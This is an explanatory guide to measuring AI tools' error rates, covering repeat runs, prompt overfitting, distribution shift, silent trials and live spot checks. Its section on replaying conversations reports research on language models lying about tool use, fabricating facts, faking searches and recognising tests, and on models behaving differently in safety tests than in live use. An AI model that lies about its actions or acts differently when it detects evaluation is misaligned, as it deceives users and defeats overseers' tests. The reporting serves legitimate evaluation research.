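A score can be much less certain when many test cases come from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school mathematics problems built from templates, where variants of one template differ mainly in names and numbers. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from ten. The loss was smaller on programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects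 gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Miller found that on one reading test, with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

An organisation can estimate ρ from an earlier test or a pilot. Estimating it from the test itself works badly when there are only a few groups. Qiu tried a standard method, resampling whole groups, on the programming tasks. With tasks from two projects, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Spreading the sample over many addresses from the start is much better.

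### Running the same cases again

A language model may answer the same case differently each time because it usually picks its words partly at random. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs could reach nine points even at a temperature of zero. Miller also advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores, because the results would then apply to a tool with different settings from the one in use.

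Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of cases + variance from the model's answers

The council can separate the uncertainty due to variation between runs from that due to the choice of cases by running the same 200 files several times. Suppose five runs produce 8, 6, 9, 7 and 10 errors. The average error rate is still 4%, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of a single run, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 1.4 points and includes both sources. Subtracting the variances (1.4² − 0.8²) and taking the square root gives about 1.1 points for the choice of cases.

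Averaging five runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation in the model's answers between runs, so the standard error falls from 1.4 points to 1.2. Running the tool once on each of 1,000 different files would have used the same number of model calls and reduced the standard error to 0.6 points. However, the extra files would need reference answers, which usually cost far more than the calls.

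A common mistake is to treat five runs of 200 files as 1,000 cases, which gives an interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, far too narrow. Another is to report only the spread between runs. Messing found that several well-known AI benchmarks do this, and advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds. AI 800-3 (2026), a report from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the test from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Repeat runs help measure accuracy on the test questions, but the council needs to know how accurate the tool is on the wider universe.

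The council could therefore report an average error rate of 4.0% over five runs, a range of 3.0% to 5.0% between runs, and a 95% interval of 2.0% to 7.7%, calculated from a single run, for the uncertainty due to the choice of files. Listing the files whose answers changed between runs is also useful, because a caseworker who gets different answers for the same file on different days will want to know why.

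### Overfitting to the test

Staff usually reword the prompt (the instructions given to the model), run the files again and keep the version with the best score. Some of the improvement is luck, and the more versions they try, the more luck inflates the best score.

Suppose someone tests 20 prompts on 200 cases, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt would appear to be about 94% accurate, 4 points better than it is.

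In practice all 20 prompts run on the same 200 cases, so their scores rise and fall together and luck inflates the highest score less. If r is the correlation between the scores, this multiplies the inflation by √(1 − r). The inflation is then 2.8 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 2 points with 0.75.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of cases. They then scored the results on 600 cases not used for selection. The final version's score on the selection cases was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. GEPA and MIPROv2, two popular programs that write and select prompts automatically, also overstated their gains with 16 cases, by as much as 26 and 7 points respectively.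 Stricter rules for accepting a new version, including a significance test, did not reliably produce better final instructions.

The remedy is a holdout set, which is a set of past cases that stay unused while staff adjust the tool. The council could split 400 files at random, use 200 to write and compare prompts, and score the chosen prompt once on the other 200. The eight errors in the worked example give a fair estimate of the tool's error rate on new cases only if the 200 files were a holdout set. If staff change the prompt because of a poor score, those files have become part of the tuning, and the next version needs to be scored on new ones.

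A small holdout set removes the bias but can still be imprecise. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused cases, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to make better use of a limited set once tuning is over and only a shortlist of prompts remains. The tester repeatedly splits a fresh set of cases in two, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, then averages the results. The average describes how well this way of choosing prompts works, not how well the winning prompt performs.

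### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

Two reasonable testers can get different results because they chose different models or prompts, even if neither tried to pick the best score. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much such choices can change results in social science. They had 18 language models label text for 37 tasks from published studies, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is left-wing. They used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

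The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Someone who searched through the models and prompts could find a "significant" difference in 94% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They could also reverse 68% of the real differences.

Those models are now old, and the researchers limited their answers to 20 tokens (word fragments), which left little room for reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found much less cause for concern with ten reasoning models, whose ratings of sentiment and toxicity deviated by an average of only 0.11 points on a scale of 1 to 7. Both results can be true, because a small shift in the labels can change a borderline conclusion. Baumann and colleagues found error rates near 70% for hypotheses close to the threshold of statistical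 significance. So a council that uses the tool's labels to claim that one landlord's tenants complain more than another's should check the claim against human labels, even if the tool's error rate is low.

Across the studies, the choice of model generally matters more than the wording of the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that model identity was the largest source of variation. In Messing's analysis of a safety test scored by three judge models, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the result and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. But a careless prompt can still badly distort the results. In another of Messing's tests, one prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%.

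Testing more cases doesn't reduce this kind of uncertainty. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small. An organisation that will use one fixed model with one fixed prompt can mostly avoid the problem by treating that combination as the tool. The error rate then applies only to that combination, and a new model version or a reworded prompt needs a new test. If another language model scores the answers, the choice of judge remains a source of error. The organisation should also record every combination it tried. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers report such choices inconsistently, so readers can't tell how much selection took place.

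### Comparing the tool with staff

A 4% error rate may be excellent or poor, depending on how often staff get the same files wrong. The council already has the staff's original decisions on the 200 files, so it can score both the staff and the tool against the panel's settled answers. If the staff made 14 errors, their error rate would be 7%.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
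| Tool right | 181 | 11 | 192 |
| Tool wrong | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

Because the tool and the staff worked on the same files, the council can use a paired test. The standard one for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the 16 files where one was right and the other wrong. If the tool and the staff were equally good, each of those files would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen about 21% of the time. The test therefore does not show that the tool is better.

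The tool's error rate is 3 percentage points lower than the staff's, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.9 points lower to 0.9 points higher. If the council had treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would have run from 7.5 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Pairing the results by file narrows the interval because some of the same files are hard for both the tool and the staff.

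Often the council only needs to know that the tool is not much worse than staff, perhaps because the tool is much faster. It can check this with a non-inferiority test. Before seeing any results, the council decides how much worse would be acceptable, say 2 percentage points. The tool passes if the whole interval lies below that margin. Here the upper end of the interval is 0.9 points, so the tool passes.

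*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing models, with bounds fixed in advance. It also adds a useful check by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If the procedure finds a difference between them, the procedure is faulty.

Miller gives a formula for how many cases a paired comparison needs. For a test that should detect a real difference 80% of the time, it comes to

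n ≈ 7.85 × variance of the paired differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

In the council's data, the tool and the staff differed on 8% of files, which gives a variance of about 0.079. Detecting a 3-point difference would require about 690 files, so the council's test was too small to find one reliably. Miller's example has a somewhat larger variance and requires 969 cases.

Repeat runs are more worthwhile when the council compares two language models. Wang found that in such comparisons, the variation in the models' answers usually exceeds the variation from the choice of cases. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

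### When fewer errors cost more

The tool passed the non-inferiority test, but that test gave missed complaints and false alarms equal weight. Suppose the council estimates that a missed complaint costs £1,000 on average and a false alarm £10.

| | Missed complaints | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 3 | 5 | 8 | £3,050 |
| Staff | 1 | 13 | 14 | £1,130 |

The tool makes fewer errors than the staff, but its errors cost nearly three times as much. The exact costs matter less than the ratio between them. The tool missed two more complaints than the staff and raised eight fewer false alarms, so its errors cost less overall only if a missed complaint costs less than four times as much as a false alarm. Few people at the council would put the ratio that low, so the council can conclude that the tool's errors cost more without agreeing on the £1,000 figure.

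The result is still uncertain because it depends on two letters. Both the tool and the staff missed one complaint, and the tool alone missed two more. If the two were equally good, both of those letters would favor the same side half the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The council should have set its non-inferiority margin for recall, or for total cost, and collected enough complaints to test it. If the tool and the staff are in fact equally good but disagree on about 10% of real complaints, it takes roughly 310 real complaints to show that the tool's recall is at most 5 percentage points worse.

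Two tools with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of error. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports this for two language models, Zephyr and Mistral, labelling hate speech, where one tended to miss harmful posts and the other to flag harmless ones. A moderation team that reviews every flag may prefer the second kind of error, but either would mislead a researcher estimating how common hate speech is. If missing a letter is the more serious error and the tool tends to make it, the council can tell the tool to flag doubtful letters as well, then test the new version on fresh files.

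### Error rates by subgroup

An error rate for a subgroup is based on fewer cases than the overall rate, so it is less certain. Suppose 160 of the council's 200 files are typed and 40 are handwritten, and each group contains four of the eight errors.

| | Errors | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 4 of 160 | 2.5% | 1.0% to 6.3% |
| Handwritten | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.0% to 23% |

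The tool's error rate on handwritten letters is four times its rate on typed ones, but the evidence for a real difference is borderline. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 5% of the time. Estimating the 10% error rate on handwritten letters to within 3 percentage points either way would take about 380 of them, so the council would have to sample them more heavily than typed ones. Recall is even harder to estimate by subgroup, because the sample has only about four handwritten complaints if handwritten letters contain complaints as often as typed ones do.

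Before the test, the council should list the subgroups it cares about. If it compares ten unrelated pairs of groups that don't really differ, there is about a 40% chance that at least one pair will show a "significant" gap at the 5% level. An unexpected, worrying gap is a good reason to collect more cases from that group, but the old cases can't confirm it.

Tuning a tool for the group it serves worst again risks selecting a version that scored well by luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 runs of a program that searches for prompts to detect toxic text in several languages. In each run, a prompt the program had not chosen seemed better on the test data, with balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity) for the worst-served group higher by 0.021 on average. This advantage disappeared when the researchers picked the best prompt on half of the test data and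 scored it on the other half.

Error rates can also vary with people's characteristics even when the tool isn't told them, because people write differently. The Department for Transport tested its comment-sorting tool for this and found no evidence of systematic differences in accuracy between the demographic groups it could observe. It also cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues in which language models' errors in coding interviews varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, though in no consistent direction. A finding of "no difference" is worth little without its interval, since a test with 40 people in a group would miss all but the largest gaps. The council should also work out the staff's error rate for each group, because if staff also get 10% of handwritten letters wrong, refusing to use the tool on those letters would not protect the people who wrote them.

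## Judging whether the result will hold for new cases

A low error rate on last year's letters helps the council only if next year's letters are similar enough to them. Statisticians call a difference between the tested cases and future ones distribution shift. Some backtest figures can remain usable after a shift, depending on what has changed.

### Changes in the cases

Overall recall can change when the mix of cases changes. The tool with a recall of 95% on typed letters and 60% on handwritten ones has an overall recall of 91.5% when one letter in ten is handwritten. If the council closes its online form and the handwritten share rises to 40%, overall recall drops to 81%, even though the tool reads each kind of letter as well as before. The separate figures for typed and handwritten letters still hold, so the council can use them to recalculate overall recall for any new mix.

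The share of positives can also change. A campaign that asks tenants to report hazards might double the share of letters containing a complaint. If the new complaints resemble the old ones, recall and specificity would stay the same, but precision, accuracy and the F1 score would change. However, the campaign may well bring in many borderline letters about loose carpets, and the tool could miss more of those.

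The correct answers may also change. In the council's original test of 1,000 files, the tool found 80 of 100 complaints. Suppose a new housing law then counts mould as a safety hazard, and another 50 of those files report mould, none of which the tool flagged. Its recall falls from 80% to 53% (80 of 150), although the files and the tool's output haven't changed. A new treatment guideline can similarly change the correct answers for a medical tool. Somebody then has to relabel the affected files under the new rule and score the tool again.

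| What changes | Example | Figures that still hold | Figures that no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | More handwritten letters | Rates within each group | Overall recall, specificity and precision |
| Share of positives | A campaign doubles the share of complaints | Recall, specificity and AUROC, if the complaints are of the same kind | Precision, accuracy and F1 score |
| Correct answer | A new law counts mould as a hazard | Scores on topics the law doesn't affect | Every measure on the topics it does affect |

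Real changes often combine these. A cold winter brings more letters about boilers, and more of those letters are complaints.

### Changes in the tool

A new model version or a reworded prompt also makes the old score out of date. If the tool looks things up before answering, so does a change to its search index. Index changes are easy to forget because the tool can retrieve different documents while the model and prompt stay the same.

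Published tests often leave out information needed to judge whether their results will hold for new cases. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of commercial eye-imaging tools reported the model version. A clinic reading one of the other studies cannot tell whether the version tested is the one now on sale.

After any change to the tool, the council should rerun the same files and compare the old and new answers file by file. Two versions can have the same error rate but get different files wrong, which matters if one of the new errors is on a file about a gas leak.

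### Tests that need only past data

An archive that covers several years already contains some evidence about shift. The simplest check is to score the tool separately for each year. Suppose the council tests 200 files from each of five years:

| Year | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 9 | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 2024 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 2025 | 16 | 8.0% |

The average is 5.6%, but 8% is a better guess for next year, and the true figure could be higher. The evidence for a trend is borderline, since one this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. A change in the staff who label the files could also explain it, as could the model having memorised more of the older outcomes, if the cases are public.

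A **time split** is a stricter version for tools that staff have trained or adjusted. The council could tune the prompt on files from 2021 to 2023 and score it on files from 2025, leaving out 2024 because the tool will typically be about a year old when people use it. A random holdout set from 2021 to 2023 would show how well the prompt works on similar files. If the error rate is 4% on that set and 8% on the 2025 files, the difference is a rough estimate of how much the delay raises the error rate. Repeating the test with other years would show whether that difference is typical.

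A **site split** leaves out one place at a time. If the council has five district offices, it tunes the tool on files from four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each office has been left out once. Recall of 92%, 91%, 90%, 88% and 70% would average 86%, but a sixth office could also have recall near 70%. Five offices are too few to estimate how likely that is. The council can also leave out one topic at a time, such as every letter about lifts. With a language model, leaving out a topic checks only whether the council's prompt and examples are too narrow, because the model's training data already included text about lifts.

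**Reweighting** makes the old cases resemble the new ones by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Each case's weight is its group's share of the new cases divided by its share of the old ones. In the test of 160 typed and 40 handwritten files, the error rate was 2.5% for typed files, 10% for handwritten files and 4% overall. If half of next year's letters are handwritten, each handwritten file gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, and each typed file gets 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. The estimated error rate rises to 6.25%. Its standard error also rises, from 1.4 percentage points to about 2.5, because the 40 handwritten files now count for half of the estimate.

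When many features change at once, testers can train a simple model to tell old files from recent ones, and use its estimates as weights:

weight ∝ P(recent given the file's features) ÷ P(old given the file's features)

Reweighting gives more weight to old files that a model scores as similar to recent ones. The recent files do not need reference answers, so the council can use last week's post. If the model can tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, the old files are too different for reweighting to work.

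Reweighting cannot fill gaps in the archive. If none of the old letters came through the new mobile app, reweighting them will not show how the tool handles app messages. Reweighting also cannot correct for unrecorded differences, outdated reference answers or a new version of the tool.

### Old cases or new ones

The newest cases are usually the most like next year's, and the model is least likely to have memorised their outcomes. But there are fewer of them, and their outcomes are less settled. If the council gets 100 complaints a year and its model came out six months ago, only about 50 complaints will have come in since. A tool that finds 43 of them has a recall of 86%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 93%.

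Many recent cases have no final answer yet, and the ones that do may be unusually simple. For example, few of an insurer's recent claims that have already closed will have gone to court. The problem is smaller when the reference answer is an expert judgement, because two experts can label last week's letters this week.

A reasonable compromise is to use a large set of older cases to compare tools and examine rare groups, and a small set of recent cases to estimate how well the chosen tool works now. The two scores should stay separate, because pooling 1,000 old cases with 50 new ones would produce a score that has a narrow confidence interval but mostly reflects how the tool performs on old cases.

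### How to run a silent trial

Tests on old files cannot show how the tool copes with the live feed of cases. A silent trial can. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for it. The steps are:

1. Fix the version of the tool, the threshold at which it flags a case and the score it needs to pass. Decide how many cases to collect.
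2. Connect the tool to the live system at the point where staff would use it. It should get the same files, in the same format and at the same time.
3. Record every output with the date and version, and hide it from everyone who handles the case. Record failures too, such as files the tool could not open.
4. Let staff work as usual. Once the outcomes are known, or experts have labelled the cases blind, match the answers to the stored outputs.
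5. Compare the results with the backtest, overall and for each important group.
6. If the tool does worse than expected, find the cause and repair it. Then run a second silent trial on new cases.

The council should decide in advance what to do if the tool flags a gas leak that staff have overlooked, because nobody should leave a tenant in danger to protect a test. Somebody outside the team could check the most serious flags, pass on real emergencies and mark those cases in the results.

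When an outcome takes too long to observe, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier one that correlates with it. For example, an insurer might use its investigator's finding after a month instead of a verdict after three years, although the two will sometimes differ.

A silent trial also tests practical matters that a backtest leaves out. McCradden and colleagues mention data security, the choice of threshold and whether the tool fits into the normal workflow.

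### The Toronto kidney model

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto revealed a failure that had not shown up in the backtest. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some of these infants need surgery, while others recover without treatment. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys would need surgery. This could spare some children years of repeated and sometimes painful tests.

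The original data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random fifth of the data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on images from new clinic visits. The doctors could not see the predictions and treated the children as usual. On 523 scans, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than random ranking. The model marked every kidney as needing surgery, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

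The researchers looked for differences between the old and new data and found three that might explain the drop. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% instead of 36%. The new images were also PNGs instead of JPEGs.

The researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which barely improved the AUROC. Then they saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again.

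| Test | Images only | Images, age and side |
|---|---|---|
| First silent trial, after the format repair | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The file format caused nearly all of the failure. Correcting for the change in age made little difference, although the change was real and a plausible cause. The share of scans showing an obstructed kidney had also risen from 11% to 26%, which should not affect AUROC by itself. Nobody could have predicted the failure by reweighting the old scans by age or splitting them by date, because the archive held only JPEGs.

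The second silent trial is the better evidence that the repair worked, since the researchers had used the first one to find the fault. But they treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, which makes the second trial's figures look more certain than they are. Another limit is that the reference answer was whether the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues note that this decision depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, and can change with clinical guidelines.

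The hospital's experience is a strong reason to run a silent trial even after an excellent backtest, because doctors using the original model would have received a warning about every kidney. Kwong and colleagues also cite the Epic sepsis model, a widely used hospital warning tool that did poorly when outside researchers tested it.

### How consistently hospitals run them

The result of a silent trial is only as reliable as its reference answers, and in many published trials these are weak or missing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria, and these differed widely in what they called the trial, why they ran it and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures such as AUROC or precision and recall. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what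 doctors established in the clinic, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others.

There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials in healthcare. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, saying that some of the trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the review and the SickKids study, leads CANAIRI, an international project that is writing guidance. She wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

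Silent trials have no standard yet, so suppliers can use the term for very different tests. A buyer should ask the supplier how many cases had a reference answer, who decided those answers, and whether those people had seen the tool's output.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Language model developers have a similar problem before each release, because they need to know how often a new model will misbehave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that OpenAI has started to use. They took conversations that users had with an older model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, they repeated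 the count on live conversations and compared the results.

The method replays past inputs without human reference answers. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release. The comparison therefore shows whether the forecast matched the later count, but not whether either was right. If the grader missed half of all lies in both sets, the forecast could still match the later count exactly. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

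The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4, and these are some of the results:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
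| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear as about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

Replaying conversations was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had previously caused bad behaviour. In 13 cases, the live rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the older test did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, replaying conversations was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

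Replaying did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. It was closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. This was the researchers' main preregistered comparison, so it deserves as much attention as the 92%. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Replaying was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

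The researchers also made some of the forecasts after the release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the live results on 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. But an organisation using such forecasts to decide whether to release a tool would have had only the first set.

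#### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The live rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the live rate had to come from the test setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that sampled the model's replies differently from the live system, a problem much like the JPEGs in Toronto.

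An organisation can run this check itself by putting a few hundred recent live cases through its test setup, using the version of the tool already in use, and comparing the results with the live output. If they differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the setup needs fixing before anyone trusts a forecast from it.

Older conversations gave worse forecasts. When Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the old chats worked worst for behaviour involving tool use and long tasks, which WildChat rarely includes. The old chats were still more useful than having no data, and outside researchers can use them without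 access to private data.

The method cannot detect rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, so a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in the test.

#### Whether models can tell a replay from live use

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the result a poor guide to live use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, mainly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

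Tasks in which the model uses tools are harder to replay convincingly, because the files and websites may have changed. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model a real and a replayed version and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the replay only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date and other aids raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

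Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks in which the judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original live traffic. The live traffic came from a mix of models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

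An AI tool's results do not always change when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable live situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for changed the score substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong. A tester should therefore present each past case with the same instructions and format as in live use, so that nothing suggests a different purpose.

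## Sampling the tool's work after it goes live

Backtests and silent trials end before anybody relies on the tool. Once staff rely on it, they stop reading most of the files and miss mistakes they would otherwise have noticed. Spot checks on a random sample of live output catch some of these mistakes.

### Designing a spot check

A computer should draw the sample from a log of everything the tool received, including files it couldn't open. Errors that staff or tenants happen to report are worth recording, but they can't replace the sample, because staff open every flagged letter and soon notice a false alarm, while a missed complaint can sit in a closed file until the tenant writes again.

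The council needs one sample of the files the tool flagged and another of the files it set aside. The first measures precision, the share of flagged files that are relevant, and the second measures the elusion rate, the share of set-aside files that are relevant. A single random sample of all files would give a poor estimate of precision because it would include too few flagged files. If the tool flags 12% of files, a random sample of 100 will include only about 12 flagged ones.

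Some of the documents a tool sets aside deserve extra checks, such as letters from a new online form or documents that the tool nearly flagged. Suppose a tool has set aside 88,000 documents. It nearly flagged 8,000 of them, and 8% of those are relevant, compared with 0.3% of the other 80,000. If reviewers split 1,500 checks evenly between the two groups and weight the results by group size, they can estimate the number of missed documents about as precisely as with 2,400 checks chosen at random from the whole set.

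*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes software that is more likely to select a file when a model's confidence score for its answer is lower. Unreliable confidence scores make the sampling less efficient, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as every file has some chance of selection and the software corrects for the unequal chances.

Reviewers should label the files blind, as in a backtest. The simplest way is to mix flagged and set-aside files in one queue without marking which is which. A reviewer who knows that the whole batch came from the set-aside pile will expect to find nothing in it.

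### Estimating what the tool missed

Suppose the tool sorts 100,000 documents, flags 12,000 and sets aside the other 88,000. Recall then takes three steps to estimate:

1. Reviewers find that 80% of the flagged sample is relevant, so the tool has found about 9,600 relevant documents.
2. They check 1,500 of the set-aside documents and find 15 relevant ones. That is an elusion rate of 1%, or about 880 missed documents.
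3. Recall is 9,600 ÷ (9,600 + 880), or about 92%.

The 95% Wilson interval for 15 in 1,500 is 0.6% to 1.6%. The tool may therefore have missed between about 530 and 1,450 documents, which puts recall between 87% and 95%. This range accounts only for sampling error in the set-aside pile. The 80% precision is also an estimate, but if it came from 500 flagged documents, its interval of 76% to 83% would move recall by less than half a percentage point either way. When recall is the main concern, most of the checks should go to the set-aside pile.

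The elusion rate means little without the number of relevant documents found. Suppose 1% of the 88,000 documents in the pile were again relevant, but the tool had found only 880 relevant documents instead of 9,600. Recall would be 880 ÷ 1,760, or 50%. With 880 found, even a sample of 1,500 with no relevant documents would be only moderately reassuring, because by the 3/n rule up to 0.2% of the pile could still be relevant and recall could be as low as 83%.

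People often confuse the two figures. New York Law Journal's *New Machines, Old Tests* describes the elusion rate as "the fraction of relevant documents the review missed". In the example above, that fraction is 8% in one case and 50% in the other, while the elusion rate is 1% in both. The article does warn that a low elusion rate can hide many misses when relevant documents are rare.

### The Broiler Chicken samples

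An elusion sample covers only the files the tool set aside. In many workflows, people then read the files it flagged and may dismiss relevant ones by mistake. The best-known design for catching both the tool's misses and the reviewers' comes from a January 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case in the federal court for northern Illinois. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the study of inconsistent document reviewers, signed the order as the court's special master.

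The order applies once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents. If the party used software to exclude some documents from human review, it must draw three random samples:

| Pile | Sample |
|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
| Documents a human reviewer marked not relevant | 500 |
| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 |

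The party mixes the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer familiar with the case then labels each one without seeing which pile it came from or its earlier label. Multiplying each pile's size by the share of its sample that is relevant gives the number of relevant documents in that pile. Recall is the number in the first pile divided by the total for all three. A purely manual review has to pass the same test, with 2,500 documents from the pile that people marked not relevant.

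ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented example to show how much the middle sample can matter:

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion-only calculation assumes the reviewers' labels are correct and gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives a recall of 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

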